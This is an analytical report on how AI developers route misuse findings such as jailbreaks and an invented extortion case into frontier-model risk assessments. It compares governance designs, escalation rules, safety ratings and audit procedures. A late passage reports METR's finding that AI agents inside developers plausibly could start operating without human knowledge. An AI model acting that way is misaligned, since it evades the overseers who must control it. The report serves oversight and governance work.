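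The officer's independence depends on what other roles they hold. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would take over the post from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and its chief technology officer. A co-founder can probably disagree with the chief executive more safely than a hired manager. But a chief science officer has a stake in the research that produces the next model. If a misuse case shows that the current model is more dangerous than the company thought, the same person has to reopen the assessment and accept any delay to the research.

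### A preparedness team and an advisory group

Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a team reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. A permanent team can ask investigators for files every week, so it should have good access to case data. Its authority is weaker, because it can bring a case to the group and the group can advise, but the company's leaders decide. An investigator may therefore have to persuade the team, the group and the leaders before anyone changes the assessment.

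Experts judge OpenAI's advisory group differently. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, likens it to the committee that the Code recommends, whose members think only about risk. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the published frameworks of twelve developers, gives full credit for a formal management-level risk committee only to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and partial credit to Meta and Amazon. The judgements may differ because the OpenAI group's members lead other parts of the company, and some may want a launch to go ahead.

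Teams can also be disbanded, and a procedure for sending findings to a specific team stops working when that happens. The Next Web counts preparedness as the third safety team that OpenAI has disbanded, after its superalignment and AGI readiness teams, although OpenAI denies disbanding preparedness.

### The incident-response lead

The incident response lead has the best access to case data, because investigators already bring their cases to that person. Making this person the owner is also the fastest option. OpenAI, for example, says its security programme can respond to incidents at any hour.

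An incident lead can contain a problem but usually has no power over the risk assessment. The lead may also lack independence, because the EU Code's model arrangement puts incident response under the executives who run research or products. Even a lead with no stake in a launch will tend to consider a case closed once the danger has passed.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies divide responsibility for risk management using the three lines model, which regulators started recommending after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The first line makes and sells the product and manages the risks that come with it. The second line consists of specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

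In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) describes who would manage, oversee and audit risks at an AI developer. Research leads and product managers would manage the risks, with the chief technology officer or chief science officer above them. A chief risk officer and the legal and compliance team would oversee that work, and internal auditors would check both groups. However, research laboratories usually had no internal auditors when Schuett wrote, and the auditors at large technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society.

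This model is meant to separate the people who take risks from those who administer the policy limiting those risks. By its definitions, Kaplan and McCandlish belonged to both groups at the same time.

Schuett doesn't say where misuse investigators belong. They probably belong with the people who manage the risk directly, because they protect a product already on sale, while risk assessors belong with the overseers. A misuse finding therefore has to pass from one line to another, and critics of the model expect trouble at that handover. Schuett cites research suggesting that overseers may not realise they see only what the people they oversee choose to show them.

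There is little evidence that the model works. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit is slightly better. In a survey of audit heads at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, though their perceptions may not be accurate.

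### An independent risk function

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, adapt these ideas to frontier AI. They want a named senior manager to own each risk and a process for quickly escalating changes in the level of risk. In their framework, a chief risk officer, supported by a central risk function, is responsible for the risk management process but makes no risk decisions. Internal auditors report separately to the board. Campos and colleagues also warn that every layer of management has reasons to pass good news upward, so leaders may receive only a small fraction of what they need to know.

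Their framework also lets a company reopen an assessment without an argument. For each risk, the company chooses indicators and sets their limits in advance. Key risk indicators, such as a model's score on a hacking test, measure the danger, and key control indicators, such as the number of jailbroken requests each month, measure how well the safeguards work. If an indicator crosses its limit, the company has to respond.

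Anthropic estimated that an effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five. A company could turn that estimate into a limit of 20% of days per quarter. If the student's jailbreak had been on a public forum for 30 of the past 90 days, the figure would be 33%, which is over the limit, and the assessors would have to reopen the estimate whether or not they thought the student mattered. Someone would still have to find out when the post first appeared to count the days.

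A count of jailbreaks could easily miss the extortion case, in which the criminals claimed to be testing their employer's systems. Campos and colleagues partly address such cases by suggesting limits based on real incidents after release, in case the earlier analysis was too optimistic.

Developers had built little of this by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no central risk function that coordinated all of a company's AI risk management, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero for internal audit. The median score for risk governance was 20%. A company that copied the best provisions from all twelve frameworks would have scored 75%, so most of what is needed already appears in at least one framework.

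*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that frontier safety practices often fit badly with established risk management. It adds that most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems, so a developer may have to adapt them.

### The four designs compared

| Design | Authority to reopen | Access to case data | Independence from launches | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single officer | Strong: approves the assessment | Weak, unless investigators must report to the officer | Depends on the officer's other job | Fast once the officer knows |
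| Preparedness team and advisory group | Moderate: can advise leaders to reopen | Good, if the team gets regular reports | Moderate: group members lead other departments | Slow, except in urgent cases |
| Incident-response lead | None | Strongest | Weak if the lead reports to a product executive | Fastest |
| Independent risk function with internal audit | Strong, if company policy grants it | Weakest: depends on what other teams send | Strongest | Probably slowest |

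The incident-response lead and the independent risk function make up for each other's weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. The incident lead can carry each case but not close it alone. A risk officer with no job in research or products can receive the case and reopen the assessment, and internal auditors can check both the lead and the officer.

### Who does what

In the table below, each of the seven steps has one accountable owner, and the risk officer is accountable for the whole path. "Subject lead" means the person in charge of assessing one kind of risk, such as cyber or biological risk.

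| Step | Does the work | Accountable | Consulted | Told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Monitoring engineers and account reviewers | Head of trust and safety | Red team, on what to look for | Threat intelligence team |
| 2. Investigate | Threat intelligence investigators | Head of threat intelligence | Account reviewers; privacy lawyers | Incident-response lead |
| 3. Escalate | The investigator on the case | Incident-response lead | Head of threat intelligence | Subject lead; risk officer in serious cases |
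| 4. Translate into evidence | Investigator and red team | Subject lead | Trust and safety team, on the failed safeguard | Risk officer |
| 5. Reopen the assessment | The assessors for that subject | Risk officer | Investigator; red team | Chief executive; head of product; board's safety committee |
| 6. Decide | Risk officer's staff, who set out the options | Chief executive | Risk officer; head of product; lawyers | Investigator; board's safety committee |
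| 7. Record and report | Risk officer's staff | Risk officer | Investigator, who checks the facts | Board's safety committee; internal audit; authorities where the law requires it |
| The whole path | Everyone above | Risk officer | The owners of the steps | Board's safety committee |

The risk officer decides whether to reopen the assessment, but the chief executive decides what to do about the model. This follows the advice of Campos and colleagues that a chief risk officer shouldn't make risk decisions. It also lets the officer admit a mistake in the assessment without choosing between safety and revenue. If the chief executive keeps a model on sale against the officer's advice, the record should contain both views.

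Subject leads are accountable for translating findings because they know the assessment best. They may also have written it, and people tend to defend their own work. This is one reason to send the completed form to the risk officer even when the subject lead thinks nothing needs to change.

Internal auditors own no step because they couldn't credibly check their own work. The head of product is consulted about customers and costs but can't block a finding. A small developer may assign several steps to one person, but whoever reopens assessments should never also run the launches.

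### Rules that make the table work

A table of names won't help much if a finding can sit unread in someone's inbox. Six rules would make that harder.

1. **The recipient must accept each handoff.** Until a named person accepts the finding, the sender still owns it. An address alone isn't enough. Campos recalls that companies set up email addresses for reports of flaws in their models after making commitments to the White House in 2023. When someone later tested the addresses, almost none of the reports led to a fix.

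2. **Time limits run from detection.** The clock doesn't restart with each new recipient. If four people in a row each had five working days, a finding could take 20 days without anyone being late. With one shared limit of five days, everyone can see who is using up the time.

3. **Silence moves the case up.** If the recipient doesn't accept a finding in time, the case-tracking software sends it to the recipient's deputy, then to the risk officer, and finally to the board's safety committee. Nobody has to complain about a colleague.

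4. **Every finding gets a written disposition.** The incident lead can't close the case without one. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that AI laboratories keep a register of decisions. It would let secrecy cover the content of a record but not its existence. The same principle would let directors count the findings about dangerous pathogens without reading the details.

5. **Investigators can appeal past the owner.** Anthropic already has a model for this in its rules on reporting breaches of its scaling policy. Staff can choose between several recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. OpenAI has a Raising Concerns Policy for employees, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). Either company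 could extend its channel to disagreements about evidence, so that an investigator wouldn't have to accuse anyone of breaking a rule.

6. **Every owner has a named deputy.** The deputy needs the owner's full powers and access to the files. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026. An investigator with an urgent finding can't wait for a company to fill a post.

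### The forty accounts, day by day

In three of the forty accounts in the invented extortion case, the model wrote a working exploit for criminals who couldn't have written one themselves. The case scores 2 for danger and 3 for relevance to the assessment on the sample severity table, so the company has five working days to write a disposition.

In the first design below, an incident-response lead handles everything and may skip the retrospective. The second design uses the responsibility table and the six rules. The case begins on a Monday (day 0).

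| Working day | Incident-response lead alone | Risk officer with the six rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Investigators link the accounts and notice the exploit. The lead takes the case within an hour, and staff ban all forty accounts. | The same happens. The investigator also gives the case its two scores. |
| 1 | The lead warns the victims and the maker of the remote-access software. | The lead does the same and sends the case to the cyber lead, who is on leave and doesn't accept it. |
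| 2 | Staff find out why the filter failed. | The software sends the case to the deputy, who accepts it. Lawyers take the rest of the day to release the logs without names. |
| 3 | Engineers correct the filter. | Engineers correct the filter. The red team starts repeating the attack on an isolated copy of the software. |
| 4 | The lead checks the correction, decides that no retrospective is needed and closes the case. | The red team succeeds. The deputy completes the form, and the risk officer reopens the assessment. |
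| 5 | Nobody is working on the case. | The chief executive decides what to do, and the risk officer's staff write the disposition. |
| 40 | Assessors preparing the next report see a one-line entry about the case and leave the assessment as it is. | The red team finishes wider tests, and the risk officer reviews the model's rating. |

The incident lead does nearly everything well. The victims get their warning on time, and the filter works again by Thursday. The case is lost on day 4, when the lead closes it without asking whether the assessment is still true. There is no disposition for the assessment, only an incident record:

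"Extortion by 40 accounts. Accounts banned, victims warned, filter corrected. No retrospective needed."

Nothing in that record is false, but an assessor who read it would have no reason to ask for the logs. Requiring the lead to write a disposition would help only a little, because the lead doesn't know the assessment well and can't reopen it, so "no change" would be the easiest thing to write.

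With the risk officer, the case loses about a day because the cyber lead is away and most of another while lawyers prepare the logs. It still meets the limit. The disposition might be:

"We withdraw the sentence 'the model cannot find and exploit vulnerabilities for small groups that lack the skill to do so themselves.' The model did this in three accounts, and the red team reproduced it in six of ten attempts. We have high confidence that the model wrote the exploit and moderate confidence that the criminals could not have succeeded without it. We will treat the model as Tier 2 until wider tests are complete. Until then, only customers whose identity we have checked may use it to develop exploits. We all agree with these findings and decisions, and the cyber lead will report the test results by day 40."

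This design could also lose the case, most likely on day 0. An investigator who looked mainly at the other 37 accounts might see an ordinary extortion campaign and score it 0 for the assessment. The case would then close with a one-line "no change", and the risk officer would never see it.

Internal auditors probably wouldn't catch that particular case. If they read 30 of the 600 cases that investigators closed in a quarter, they would have a 5% chance of picking it. Audits are much better at catching repeated mistakes. If investigators had made the same mistake in 40 of the 600 cases, the auditors would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one.

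### Objections to a single owner

One owner could become a bottleneck, but the load may be lighter than it looks because the risk officer answers for the whole path while others do most of the work. Suppose 60 of the 600 cases in a quarter bear on an assessment and six seriously contradict one. If a subject lead takes an hour to check each of the 60, that is about a week and a half of work, spread over three months and several people. The risk officer would have to consider reopening an assessment about once every two weeks. Several cases could still arrive together, for example after someone publishes a new jailbreak. The deputy can take some of them, and the board will see from the number of late findings whether the officer needs more staff.

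A better argument for shared ownership is that no single person knows enough about biology, hacking and the company's products. Under the responsibility table, the owner must therefore consult experts in each area. Schuett accepts that a company can split responsibility for risk between executives, but he usually advises against it because it can dilute responsibility. He notes that the three lines model is often criticized for the same reason.

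A company could sensibly require two people to approve a model's release, so that either can stop a dangerous launch, but require only one person's approval to reopen a risk assessment. If reopening also required both, either could keep a mistaken assessment in place.

The rules don't require anyone to delay a ban or a call to the police to fill in a form, and nobody should. Investigators may still object that paperwork slows urgent work, and Schuett notes that critics of the three lines model also complain about bureaucracy and cost. Most cases, however, need only a score and a one-line reason. The full form might take an investigator and a tester several hours, but it is only for the few cases that could change the assessment. A more serious problem is that a busy investigator may give a case a low score to avoid the form. The subject lead's staff could make this less likely by drafting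 most of the form from the case file, and auditors should look for scores that seem too low.

The hardest objection to answer is that an owner who reports to the chief executive isn't independent. The chief executive can cut the officer's budget, block a promotion or appoint someone more agreeable. Schuett suggests that a chief risk officer should report to the board's risk committee as well as the chief executive. A company could go further and require the committee's consent to dismiss the officer or cut the budget. Neither measure would help much if the directors didn't want to hear bad news.

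*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators who scrutinise a developer's risks take a serious concern to a government body if the board or another oversight body fails to deal with it. The developer and the evaluators would agree beforehand on the conditions for doing so, which body would receive the findings, and how to share sensitive evidence. A company could write similar terms for misuse findings, although it would also have to protect the user's privacy.

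Automatic escalation gives the officer some protection even without these measures. If the chief executive asks the officer to hold a finding until after a launch, the officer can truthfully answer that the software will send it to the directors on Friday.

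## Checking from outside whether findings reach the risk assessment

Outsiders would have trouble noticing if a company appointed a risk officer and wrote strict rules on escalation, then ignored them. The best-known ratings of AI developers mainly grade published documents. Reviewers who are given internal access usually study the models or check the company's written procedures.

### What the ratings measure

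For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, collected evidence until 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. It sorted this evidence into 37 indicators across six domains. Each expert graded the domains they knew best and decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. On a scale where an A is 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (C) and Google DeepMind with 2.01 (C).

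The index does not grade monitoring after release separately. It combines monitoring with security and safeguards in a single indicator, one of four used to grade safety frameworks. Risk governance is another of the four. A separate domain, Governance and Accountability, mostly covers company structure and whistleblowing.

The institute lists OpenAI's regular reports on malicious use among the company's signs of progress. OpenAI gets this credit for publishing them, whether or not its risk assessors read them. A new indicator comes closer to testing what companies do, because it covers serious incidents that became public and how each company responded. But it wouldn't cover the student's jailbreak, which harmed nobody and never made the news.

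SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, has rated developers since October 2024. At first it considered everything they published, but it now scores only their safety frameworks. In 2025 it put Anthropic first with 35% and rated no company better than "weak". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI staff, gives more detailed scores for twelve companies, based on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores range from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

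The criteria below are the closest to the path a misuse finding has to take.

| Criterion | Highest score | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that safeguards still work | Anthropic and OpenAI, 43% | Six companies at 10% or less |
| Looking for new kinds of risk after release | Meta and Cohere, 50% | Nine at 10% or less |
| Adding newly found risks to the company's risk models | Meta, 75% | Ten at 10% or less |
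| Naming risk owners | Microsoft, 75% | Seven at 10% or less |
| Escalation procedures | NVIDIA, 75% | Five at 10% or less, including Google DeepMind and Meta |
| Reporting risks to senior managers and the board | Anthropic and OpenAI, 75% | xAI and Cohere at 0% |

No company scored best on both naming risk owners and escalation. Microsoft scored best on risk owners but 10% or less on escalation, so an investigator there might have known whom to tell without having a procedure for telling them.

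Some of the high scores are weaker than they look. Meta scored 75% for a process that starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from end to end, and the student's jailbreak wouldn't show that a model can do this. Anthropic scored 50% for escalation partly for promising incident procedures that its current policy no longer lists.

SaferAI's researchers also lowered one of Google DeepMind's scores because version 3.0 of its framework replaced a list of what its monitoring should draw on with the general phrase "post-market monitoring". The list in version 2.0 had included "misuse or misuse attempt incidents". Version 3.1 mentions incidents again, but it came too late to be included in the study.

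METR's comparison, which found accountability provisions in all twelve policies, is simpler. It records which of nine common elements each policy contains, without scoring them. Nine of the policies say when or how often the company will evaluate its models, and all twelve include plans for updating the policy. But a company can plan to update its policy without ever revising its assessment of a particular model. None of the nine elements is about learning from misuse.

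### Where the raters disagree

Five companies appear in both the institute's index and the SaferAI study. In the table, "risk treatment" is SaferAI's score for safeguards and monitoring together.

| Company | Institute: safety frameworks | Institute: governance and accountability | SaferAI: risk treatment | SaferAI: risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 38% | 35% |
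| Google DeepMind | C | C- | 27% | 12% |
| Meta | C- | D+ | 20% | 15% |
| xAI | D | F | 5% | 16% |

The Future of Life Institute ranks Google DeepMind above Meta in both domains, but SaferAI ranks Meta slightly higher on governance and overall. SaferAI's researchers explain that they score only explicit commitments and that Google's framework relies more on discretionary wording. The institute's experts also saw research, survey answers and companies' records on whistleblowing. This difference in evidence probably explains xAI's results too. Its framework described risk owners and whistleblower protections, which earned it points from SaferAI, but the institute's experts gave it an F for governance.

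METR and SaferAI read mostly the same documents but disagree about whether companies say how often they evaluate their models. METR finds this in nine policies. SaferAI gives seven of the twelve companies 10% or less for it, so at least four companies get credit from METR and almost none from SaferAI. METR accepts a vague mention, while SaferAI expects a regular schedule.

Some differences come from timing. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, and the institute assessed the version from April 2026. Meta has also changed its framework since SaferAI scored it. According to the institute, Meta now has a Director of Alignment and Risk who is responsible for carrying out risk assessment and mitigation from start to finish. An investigator at Meta would probably know whom to contact.

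The raters agree that Anthropic comes first and OpenAI second, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems. The institute's own experts graded the safety frameworks, but they used SaferAI's list of indicators and much of the evidence SaferAI had gathered. SaferAI also discloses that it helped G42, which came third in the study, write its framework.

### Promises and practice

A company can do well in these ratings even if a misuse finding has never led it to revise a risk assessment. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that they may overrate companies that make detailed promises but don't keep them. They cite xAI, which committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public summary of such results). The researchers may also underrate a company that does careful work but writes little about it. Google DeepMind's 12% for risk governance could reflect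 poor governance, or good governance that the company described in only three uninformative sentences.

The institute has the same difficulty, because it can't check most companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already pointed to a persistent gap between the governance companies publish and what they do in practice. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends using the scores to compare how companies govern themselves, not how safely their products work.

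The ratings also predate the strongest evidence of practice, Anthropic's decision in August 2026 to raise two of its risk ratings.

Readers can do a rough check by looking in a company's next risk assessment for the cases from its latest threat report. A good case to look for is the stolen access key that thieves used for about three weeks, described in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish its next Risk Report by mid-February 2027. If that report's discussion of stolen keys takes the three weeks into account, the finding probably reached the assessors. If it doesn't, they may have missed the case or considered it and decided not to mention it, and only someone with inside access could find out which.

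### Reviewers with inside access

Anthropic's roughly annual outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it won't cover misuse findings until the Responsible Scaling Policy has a procedure for them. If the policy required a written decision on how to handle every serious finding, the reviewer would have to check for those decisions, even if the terms of the review stayed the same.

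The outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports examine the substance of the assessment, so misuse evidence is relevant to their work. Even without case files, they could ask in their follow-up questions which misuse cases the drafters considered and whether any investigator disagreed with the result, and a vague answer would be worth reporting.

OpenAI has used outside testers for years. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that check claims about capabilities and safeguards. A tester might discover that the student's jailbreak still works, but finding out what OpenAI did with the student's file would require a separate investigation.

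OpenAI's embedded assessments, from November 2026, put outside evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in a better position to ask where the investigators send their files. It is unclear whether the evaluators' scope includes misuse findings. All four organisations are known mainly for studying models. Apollo Research, for example, tests them for deception, and Goodfire examines their internal workings, so the evaluators may concentrate on what OpenAI's models do when nobody intends harm. Still, evaluators who already work with OpenAI's staff would need little more than permission to ask about the files.

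Four competing AI developers have shown that they will share confidential information with the same outside evaluator when the terms suit them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used those models themselves. METR studied whether AI agents inside the companies could start operating without human knowledge, and concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to do so on a small scale. This work wasn't about misuse by customers.

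Audits may soon become more common. Illinois' SB 315, which the institute counts among state laws in force or due to take effect, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. These auditors, and those that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord, could overlook misuse findings if they check only whether a company followed its framework.

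The institute's reviewers point out that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. An auditor who hopes to be hired again is also less independent. To address this, the board's safety committee could choose the auditor and receive the report directly.

### An auditor's procedure

An auditor can test whether findings get from investigators to risk assessors without knowing much about biology or hacking. The procedure below uses the two scores from the sample severity table, one for danger and one for relevance to the risk assessment.

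1. Get a list of every misuse case closed in the past year, straight from the case-tracking software. Compare it with the enforcement record to see whether any cases are missing.
2. Pick a random sample from the cases that scored 2 or 3 on either question. A sample based on danger alone would never include the student's jailbreak.
3. Ask for the disposition of each case and the date on which someone wrote it. Don't count any that staff wrote after they heard about the audit.
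4. Trace each disposition to the risk assessment. If it promised a correction, look for the new wording. If it was "no change", check that the reason actually answers the finding.
5. Interview the investigator without a manager present. Ask whether anyone reported the outcome back, and whether the disposition describes the case fairly.
6. Work backwards from the assessment. Choose a few important claims, such as one that no working jailbreak is publicly available, and search the case files for evidence against them.

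Financial auditors also work in both directions. They trace invoices into the accounts to check whether anything is missing, and trace accounting entries back to invoices to check whether the entries are real. Here, working backwards from the risk assessment can turn up a case that the sample left out because an investigator wrongly scored it 0.

The auditor rarely needs to know who the user was. The company can remove names and dangerous details from the files, as long as someone independent checks that it hasn't also removed material that embarrasses the company.

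#### An example with 24 cases

Suppose an auditor draws 24 serious cases from a company's files, eight each about cyberattacks, influence campaigns and biology. Eighteen of them (75%) have a disposition. A manager might reasonably call that a decent result for a new process.

The process produced a disposition in every cyber and influence case but in only two of the eight biological ones. If dispositions went missing at random, the chance that all six missing ones would fall in the same category is about 1 in 1,600, so the auditor should look for a cause specific to biology.

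According to the interviews, all six investigators sent their findings to the biology lead, who left in the spring. The messages still go to that person's old inbox, which nobody is assigned to read. Appointing a new lead and a deputy would fix this and is much cheaper than retraining every investigator. Eight cases are too few to give a reliable rate for biology, so the auditor should also read the remaining biological files.

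The company's own statistics could easily hide this problem. Suppose it closed 400 serious cases during the year, of which 300 were about cyberattacks, 80 about influence campaigns and 20 about biology. If the sample's rates hold for all 400, 385 have a disposition. The company could truthfully report a rate of 96% even though 15 of the 20 biology cases have none. It should publish the rate for each category, or at least give it to the board.

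A disposition doesn't prove that the finding reached the assessment, either. In this example, the auditor discovers that two of the 18 dispositions included a promise of a correction that nobody made. Findings therefore reached the assessment in 16 of the 24 cases, or 67%.

### How a company could game the result

Once managers know that an auditor will count dispositions, they have a reason to improve the result in the easiest way, which could be to lower the severity labels. If staff changed the six biological cases from severity 3 to 1, those cases would drop out of the audit. The auditor would then find dispositions for all 18 remaining cases, although nobody had read any more findings.

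The best evidence of whether findings reach the risk assessment is in the case-tracking software, provided that it records every change to a score, with the time and the name of the person who made it. The auditor should read every case whose score went down, especially if the change came after the time limit had passed or shortly before the audit. There may be only a few dozen of these cases, so the auditor doesn't need to take a sample.

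Some scores fall for good reasons. An investigator may discover that an alarming piece of code doesn't work, or that a suspected weapon maker is a novelist. In those cases the file should contain the new fact that justified the change.

If staff know that someone reviews changes to scores, they may score cases too low from the start. To detect this, the auditor can ask an experienced investigator from outside the team to score a mixed batch of cases without seeing the original scores. Some disagreement is normal, but it should go in both directions. If the second scorer raises nine cases and lowers one, the original scores are probably too low. If errors in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided toward higher scores would happen about 1% of the time.

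The auditor should also compare the share of high scores from one quarter to the next. A sudden fall could mean the company's filters have improved, but then the number of successful jailbreaks should have fallen too.

The audit covers only closed cases, so staff could keep awkward ones out of it by leaving them open. To catch this, the auditor should ask for a list of open cases past their time limit. Staff could also write "no change, already covered by the assessment" in every file. An auditor who reads 18 dispositions in a row will notice the repetition, and can ask the assessors to point to the sentence that covers each case.

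Interviews will be harder for managers to game, since investigators tend to remember the cases that worried them. But investigators have to feel free to talk. An investigator at OpenAI could understandably be nervous about meeting an outside auditor after the dispute over whether the company fired a safety employee for how he communicated with METR. Before the interviews begin, the company should give staff written permission to discuss any case in the sample and list the details they have to leave out.
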